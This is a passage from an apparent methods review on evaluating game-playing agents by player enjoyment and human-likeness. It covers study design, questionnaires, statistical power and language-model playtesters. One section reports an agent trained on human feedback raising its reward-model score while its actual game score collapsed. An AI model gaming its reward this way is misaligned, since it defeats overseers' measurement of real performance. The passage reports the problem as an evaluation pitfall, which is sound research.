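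The most direct evidence in favour comes from an old study, *Bots Trained to Play Like a Human are More Fun* (2008). Soni and Hingston trained neural networks to play a shooting game like a person and asked gamers to compare them with a hand-coded bot. The gamers clearly preferred the networks. However, the study compared imitation only with scripting, so it doesn't show how a bot trained to win would have done.

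*Desirable Behaviors for Companion Bots in First-Person Shooters* (Friedman, 2019) tested teammates in *Unreal Tournament 2004*. One teammate, Ethan, was a simplified version of the BotPrize winner without its adjustments for human-like play. Players preferred Ethan to another bot by 17 to 13, a split that chance could easily produce. Ethan also had more sophisticated combat behaviour, so players may have liked having a capable teammate and not missed the human-like play.

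*Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) describes strategy-game enemies that learn to imitate the player they will face. Most participants were more satisfied with these enemies than with the standard ones, but the difference was small because they rated both highly. The agents moved much like the players they had learned from but copied their attacks less well. Participants whose own play had trained the agents found the enemy's tactics more predictable and less varied than a control group did, so an opponent may be human-like and still predictable.

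The Electronic Arts players rated the language-model team highest for both enjoyment and human-likeness. This is consistent with human-like opponents being more fun, but that team also gave people the closest matches, and a close match can be enjoyable however the opponent moves.

Players can also enjoy a game more because of who they think they are facing. In *Can Machines Think?*, 20 people played a game of cooperation and betrayal against what they believed were a computer, two kinds of robot and a person. They reported more fun with more human-like partners, although their choices did not differ reliably between partners.

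Ito's wider review includes 11 studies that misled players about their opponent, and in 10 of them the opponent was always a computer. In the pooled analysis, the gap between human and computer opponents was 0.44 standard deviations for motivation, which psychologists often treat as a measure of enjoyment. The estimates for emotion and arousal were much larger but came from only two or three studies.

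More humanlike behaviour might therefore increase enjoyment partly by making players believe that a person controls the character. That benefit would probably shrink once the game labels the character as a bot. Milani and colleagues wanted characters that convince players without deceiving them, so they asked their judges about realistic movement rather than about who was in control.

What players want may also depend on the agent's role. The Electronic Arts players took varied behaviour as a sign of a human opponent, but some *Overcooked* players gave slightly higher ratings to a partner that always went round the kitchen the same way. Irregular movement could make a teammate harder to work with, even though it makes an enemy more convincing.

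## Measuring what players think of an agent

An agent's ratings depend on who judges it, which questions they answer and whether they have just won. Researchers decide most of this before the first match, and a poor choice can hide a training signal's effect or suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

### Players, spectators and labellers

Only a player can report what an agent is like to play with, but spectators cost less and are a fair substitute for some questions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people watching recordings ranked the Playhouse agents in a similar order to live partners, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. But both groups judged whether the agent had succeeded, and a spectator may not notice other things that affect the player, such as a teammate taking a resource the player wanted.

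Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people judged a bot's human-likeness more accurately from a third-person view than from the bot's first-person view.

Labellers are often even further from the intended audience. Those who judged the Atari and Playhouse agents followed instructions about progress on a task, so their choices are weak evidence of whether someone playing for fun would want the agent around. Players also differ, and one scheme that Świechowski and Ślęzak describe has seven types, including the tactician, the storyteller and the casual gamer. An average can hide such differences. If 60% of players rate an agent 1 point above its rival and 40% rate it 1.5 points below, the average difference is zero. A study should therefore recruit the people the agent is for and decide in advance which groups to report separately.

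### Ratings and choices

A rating lets a player say that two agents are both bad, or that one is much better than the other. But people use scales differently, and their answers can bunch at one end, as the high satisfaction scores in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* did.

Asking players to choose between two agents avoids that problem, but the agent they choose may still be poor. The language-model team at Electronic Arts won the vote for human-likeness even though its average rating was below neutral. Asking for both ratings and choices makes up for the weaknesses of each.

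People may also give the answer they think the researchers want, so McKee and colleagues let participants in their third *Coins* experiment choose whether to play another round with the agent or alone. This resembles a real player's choice to keep a bot on the team. However, researchers cannot tell from the choice alone why a player made it, and a player may keep a dull partner because it earns them money.

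Money can also distort ratings. In the first *Coins* experiment, participants received \$2.50 plus 10 cents per point, and the average bonus was \$7.43. About three quarters of their pay therefore depended on the score, so they had a financial reason to value points, unlike someone playing for fun. Paying participants a flat fee removes this incentive.

### Winning and skill

Players who have just won may rate the agent more favorably because they won. Researchers can record the match result and adjust the ratings for it, but this may remove too much. For example, the retrained *Honor of Kings* agent doubled the less skilled players' multiple kills, and subtracting the effect of those kills from its ratings would hide part of what it had been trained to do.

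Matching the agents for strength before the test keeps differences in skill from affecting the result, so it shows whether players prefer one way of playing at a given level of skill. A separate test at full strength shows which training method gives players the better agent overall, including any gain or loss in skill.

Agents' skill has to be matched using games against people. The rule-based bots at Electronic Arts narrowly beat the language-model team when the two met, but won only about half as often against human players. Researchers should also avoid weakening an agent with random actions, because this makes it look clumsy and less natural. They can instead save many versions during training and pick those that win equally often. The agents' skill should be close to the players' own, since Świechowski and Ślęzak expect both very weak and very strong agents to seem inhuman.

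### Order, novelty and expectations

Players may still be learning the controls when they meet the first agent, and they judge later agents against it. One participant in the study by Hösch and colleagues described the rule-based bots as having "Lower precision compared to other two blocks". A practice match gives players time to learn the controls beforehand. Counterbalancing, in which equal numbers of players meet the agents in each possible order, keeps any one agent from always benefiting from its position. Three agents can appear in six orders, so 15 players cannot be divided equally among the orders.

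The effect of novelty is harder to control for in a single session. Players may enjoy a talking teammate for an hour but tire of it after a week. The rounds of *Coins* lasted one minute each, and the whole first experiment took about 22 minutes, which is too short to show whether a preference lasts. If players return on several days and their preference for one agent over another weakens, the early preference may have come from novelty, or players may have learned to work with the agent they liked less.

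Players' expectations also affect results. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI system was helping them, although the system was fake. This happened even when the researchers told them to expect poor performance, so a modest description is not enough to cancel the effect. In a blinded test, every agent has the same description, and neither the players nor the staff running the sessions know how each one was trained.

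### How many players a study needs

In the Electronic Arts study, 9 of 15 players chose the language-model team as most human-like, 5 chose the score-trained bots and 1 chose the rule-based bots. Hösch and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027, though a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.04. Either figure suggests that the votes were not spread evenly over the three kinds of bot, but this does not show that players found the language-model team more human-like than the score-trained bots.

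To test that, set aside the one vote for the rule-based bots. If the other 14 players had chosen by tossing a coin, the probability of 9 or more votes for the language-model team would be

P(9 or more) = (2,002 + 1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 3,473 / 16,384 = 0.21

Each number in the brackets is the number of ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 votes. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the other bots, which doubles the probability, so chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time. With 14 votes, only a split of 12 to 2 or wider would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

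A larger study can detect a smaller preference. Suppose 60% of players truly prefer one agent, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold. The number of choices they need is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² = 194

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The 0.5 and √(0.6 × 0.4) are the standard deviations of a single choice with no preference and with a 60/40 preference. The 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%.

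| True preference | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55/45 | 783 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
| 70/30 | 47 |

With 14 choices, a significance test would detect a true 60/40 preference about 4% of the time. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that players have no preference.

The formula assumes that choices are independent, but choices made by the same person are not. In the ranking test of the robot-hand study by Luqman and colleagues, 22 people each judged 21 pairs of videos, for 462 choices in total. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.1, those 462 choices would carry about as much information as 462 / (1 + 20 × 0.1) = 154 independent choices. Showing everyone the same few clips reduces the information further.

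Asking players to rate two agents can require fewer players than asking which one they prefer, because ratings record the size of a difference as well as its direction. If the differences between players' ratings of the two agents follow a bell curve, a 60/40 preference corresponds to an average difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 120 players with ratings, compared with 194 with preferences alone.

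### Player-experience questionnaires

A single question about fun is quick but noisy. Standard questionnaires have several questions about each part of the experience, and researchers average the answers. In the Player Experience Inventory (PXI), players rate three statements about each of ten qualities on a scale from −3 to +3. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) lists five functional qualities (ease of control, challenge, progress feedback, goals and rules, and audio-visual appeal) and five psychosocial ones (meaning, immersion, mastery, curiosity and autonomy). Three more statements measure enjoyment.

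Researchers sometimes average all the qualities the PXI measures into one score, but *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) cites a study of 1,518 players that supports keeping them separate. An overall average could hide the fact that an agent made a game more challenging but left players with less freedom.

| Questionnaire | Format | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXI | 33 statements, including enjoyment | Changes in challenge, mastery, autonomy or enjoyment | Whether the agent caused the change, and whether it seemed human |
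| Player Experience of Need Satisfaction (PENS) | 21 items in five groups | Changes in players' motivation | Which of the agent's actions mattered |
| Ubisoft Player Experience Questionnaire (UPEQ) | 21 items | Whether players feel free, capable and connected to others | How natural or skilled the agent seems |
| Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ), core module | 33 items | Feelings during a session | Differences between feelings that its seven scales may not separate reliably |

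*From Solo to Social* (2025), a study of exercise games, chose PENS over PXI because PENS focuses on motivation. *Who's Watching Me?* (2023) describes the five groups of questions in PENS. *The BIRAFFE2 Experiment* (2020) used the GEQ but noted that nobody had confirmed its seven-part structure.

All four questionnaires are mainly about the game. A typical PXI statement, from the survey in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), is "I thought the game was easy to control". Such answers can show that a session went better, but not what the agent contributed. *Playing With Neuroscience* (2024) points out that PXI and PENS measure the overall experience and do not tie it to particular events. One infuriating mistake by a teammate may therefore not show up in the average.

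Some questions need adapting for an AI teammate. *Exploring Asymmetric Roles in Mixed-Ability Gaming* (2021) dropped a UPEQ item about whether other players were friendly because its participants were not playing with strangers. Researchers studying agents would have to decide whether "other players" includes the agent.

Questions unrelated to the agent can serve as a check on the other answers. If two versions of a game differ only in the agent, players should give them similar scores for audio-visual appeal. A clear gap would suggest that players' general mood was affecting all their answers.

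### Two scales for teamwork

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires about the partner rather than the game. The team tested the questionnaires on 409 people: 94 students playing *Hanabi*, 182 online participants checking facts with chatbots, and 133 electric-car drivers who used Tesla's trip planner.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about a partner's behaviour, such as whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the player's own contribution. People rate each statement from 1 to 6, and both scales have versions for human partners. The drivers answered only the cooperativity scale because a trip planner isn't really a teammate.

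Each student played two *Hanabi* games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

| Average score, from 1 to 6 | Human | Rule-based agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

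The trained agent scored clearly lower than the other partners on both scales. It had learned by playing with the rule-based agent, and agents with a single training partner often play badly with anyone else, so its scores don't show that trained agents in general make bad teammates. The smaller gap between the human and the rule-based agent was statistically reliable for cooperativity but not for the overall teaming score. After the games but before the questionnaires, Attig and colleagues told players whether each partner was human, which may have influenced the answers.

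Players rated their own contribution about equally high with every partner. Their answers to the three statements about it had a consistency of only 0.37 to 0.50, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some of the statements also suit *Hanabi* badly. For example, players can hardly say whether a partner put the team's goal before its own, because the game gives everyone the same goal. That statement would make more sense in *Honor of Kings*, where a teammate can pursue a win at the player's expense.

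The cooperativity scale may not clearly distinguish a helpful partner from a skilled one. In *Hanabi*, its correlation with perceived competence ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. Researchers also do not yet know how scores on either scale relate to team performance or change over a long partnership. Neither scale measures enjoyment, so players could rate an agent highly and still find it dull to play with.

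### When the judge also trained the agent

An agent trained on human feedback is trained to raise its score from a reward model. If the same model is then used to evaluate the agent, a high score shows only that the training raised that score. In Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw the predicted reward keep rising while the actual game score collapsed.

Fitting a new reward model to new comparisons helps, because the new model is less likely to repeat the first one's accidental errors. But if the same labellers make the comparisons, the new model will also learn their tastes. Suppose it predicts 90% of the labellers' choices correctly, the labellers agree with players on 70% of pairs, and the two kinds of disagreement are independent. The model then matches players' choices on only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of pairs, although a test against the labellers' choices would show 90%.

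| Who or what grades the agent | Can reveal that the agent exploits the reward model | Can reveal that labellers and players want different things |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that trained it | No | No |
| A new reward model from the same labellers | Sometimes | No |
| The same labellers, watching new play | Usually | No |
| New players | Usually | Yes |

Asking the original labellers what they think of the agent is still worthwhile because it shows whether the agent learned what they were trying to teach. But if they rewarded a habit that players dislike, they may also approve of that habit in the finished agent.

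### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

People who give feedback may also be poor judges of its effects. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied 280 people who corrected an agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and replaced actions they disagreed with. The computer then chose the policy, from a set trained in advance, that best matched all their corrections so far. The new policy sometimes scored lower in the game than the old one, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

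One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board they had just given feedback on, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When the new policy was worse on average across 18 test boards, people who saw the feedback board again kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw the board with the biggest difference between the policies were right 72.7% of the time. Seeing the agent correct a familiar mistake probably made the new policy look better, even if it did worse on other boards.

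The feedback board was more useful for judging the agent on that board. When the update had helped there, people who saw the feedback board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the biggest-difference group. They were also slightly more likely to say they understood how their feedback had changed the agent. The two groups were similarly satisfied with the demonstrations overall, so satisfaction was a poor indicator of whether people could spot a harmful update.

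At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. In the biggest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference, so their trust was less closely tied to how well the agent played.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because the game had a known score. Naturalness and enjoyment have no such score, though a program could still look for situations where two policies act most differently. The participants also knew that their own corrections had caused the change. A test of a feedback-trained agent should therefore use unfamiliar situations and people who did not help train it.

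### Language models as playtesters

Language models can judge far more matches than a panel of players. *PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them as judges of card games in October. A model plays against opponents that move at random, and the computer records the information shown to the model, its available moves and the moves it chose. A model then reads this record and rates 12 aspects of the experience, nine from the Player Experience Inventory (PXI) and three from a questionnaire about challenge. In a separate request, a model gives the game an overall rating.

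Five models judged records from the same 91 games without knowing which model had played. They largely agreed on which games were better. When the other four placed one group of games above another, the fifth put between 78% and 96% of the pairs in the same order. After the researchers allowed for preferences that all five shared, no model reliably favoured its own play.

The models agreed less on the reasons for their ratings than on the rankings. GLM's and DeepSeek's rankings had a correlation of 0.65, but when the researchers compared which aspects went with high overall ratings, the correlation was only 0.26. In one game that ended in a 13–0 win, GLM gave 7 out of 10 for smooth progress, while Qwen gave 2 and emphasised the lack of challenge. A developer who asked what to fix could therefore get different advice from each model.

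Chai and colleagues also used five personas, written descriptions of players such as a "Thrill Seeker", to improve games. For each persona, they estimated which aspects of a game went with high ratings, had a model rewrite a rule to change one of those aspects, and tested the new version with the same persona. Across 30 games and five personas, ratings rose in 39 of the 150 cases, stayed the same in 107 and fell in 4.

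The average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.33 on a ten-point scale where 3 means unlikely to play again. The Thrill Seeker persona's average rating rose by 1.17 points, accounting for more than half of the total gain, while that of a persona interested in stories rose by only 0.07.

Each persona guided the changes to a game, played the new version and rated it, which is circular in the same way as grading an agent with its own reward model. No people played the games. The system correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar games a persona would rate higher 82% of the time, but this measures how well it predicts a simulated player's ratings. The models could also agree with one another for reasons that human players do not share.

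The study tested changes to rules, not agents, and a text record suits card games better than action games. Such a record may show that a teammate reached the goal but not that its camera jerked on the way. For now, simulated playtesters are better suited to screening, such as finding agents that get stuck or levels that end too quickly. Before relying on their ratings of agents, researchers should compare them with people's ratings of the same agents, then check whether the two also match on agents left out of that comparison.

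### A fair test

Researchers could extend the two-agent comparison from the opening section to three teammates in a team game: one trained on the score, one on recordings of human play and one on human feedback. The test could run as follows:

1. Researchers train a network to imitate human players and make three copies. One copy continues to imitate, one learns from the game score, and one learns from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. All three have the same information, reaction time and amount of further training. The researchers repeat the whole process four times, so that one lucky training run cannot decide the result.
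2. The labellers are people who play this kind of game. They choose the teammate they would rather play with, since asking which clip shows more progress would bring the score back in.
3. A pilot group plays with saved versions of each agent. The researchers choose versions with similar win rates, close to what these players achieve with human teammates.
4. The researchers recruit new players for a flat fee. None of them has labelled clips or joined the pilot. Every agent has the same label, "AI teammate", and the session staff do not know which is which.
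5. After a practice match, each player has two ten-minute matches with each agent, then answers the questions below before meeting the next one.
6. At the end, players compare each pair of agents on the same three qualities and choose a teammate for one more ten-minute match. They return a week later and repeat the test.

| Quality | Question after playing with each agent |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | How much did this teammate play like a person? |
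| Effectiveness | How much did this teammate help you and the team? |
| Enjoyment | How much did you enjoy playing with this teammate? |

The PXI enjoyment statements and the cooperativity scale could supplement these questions. The researchers should name enjoyment as the main outcome beforehand, so that they cannot pick whichever of the three gives the best result.

Three agents make three pairs to compare, and dividing the 0.05 significance threshold among them raises the number of players needed from 194 to 259. Recruiting 264 would allow 11 players for each combination of the six orders and four training runs. At seven ten-minute matches per player, the first session would take 308 hours of play, not counting practice, compared with 100 to 200 hours for the *Honor of Kings* test. The study could still easily miss a 55/45 preference.

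If players enjoyed the feedback-trained agent more than the other two, the feedback would be the most likely reason. If they preferred it to the score-trained agent but not to the imitator, copying people might be enough to explain the preference. Starting all three agents from imitation makes the comparison cleaner, but it may also narrow the differences because the score-trained agent keeps some human habits. Another group of players should therefore try the agents at full strength, along with one trained on the score from scratch.
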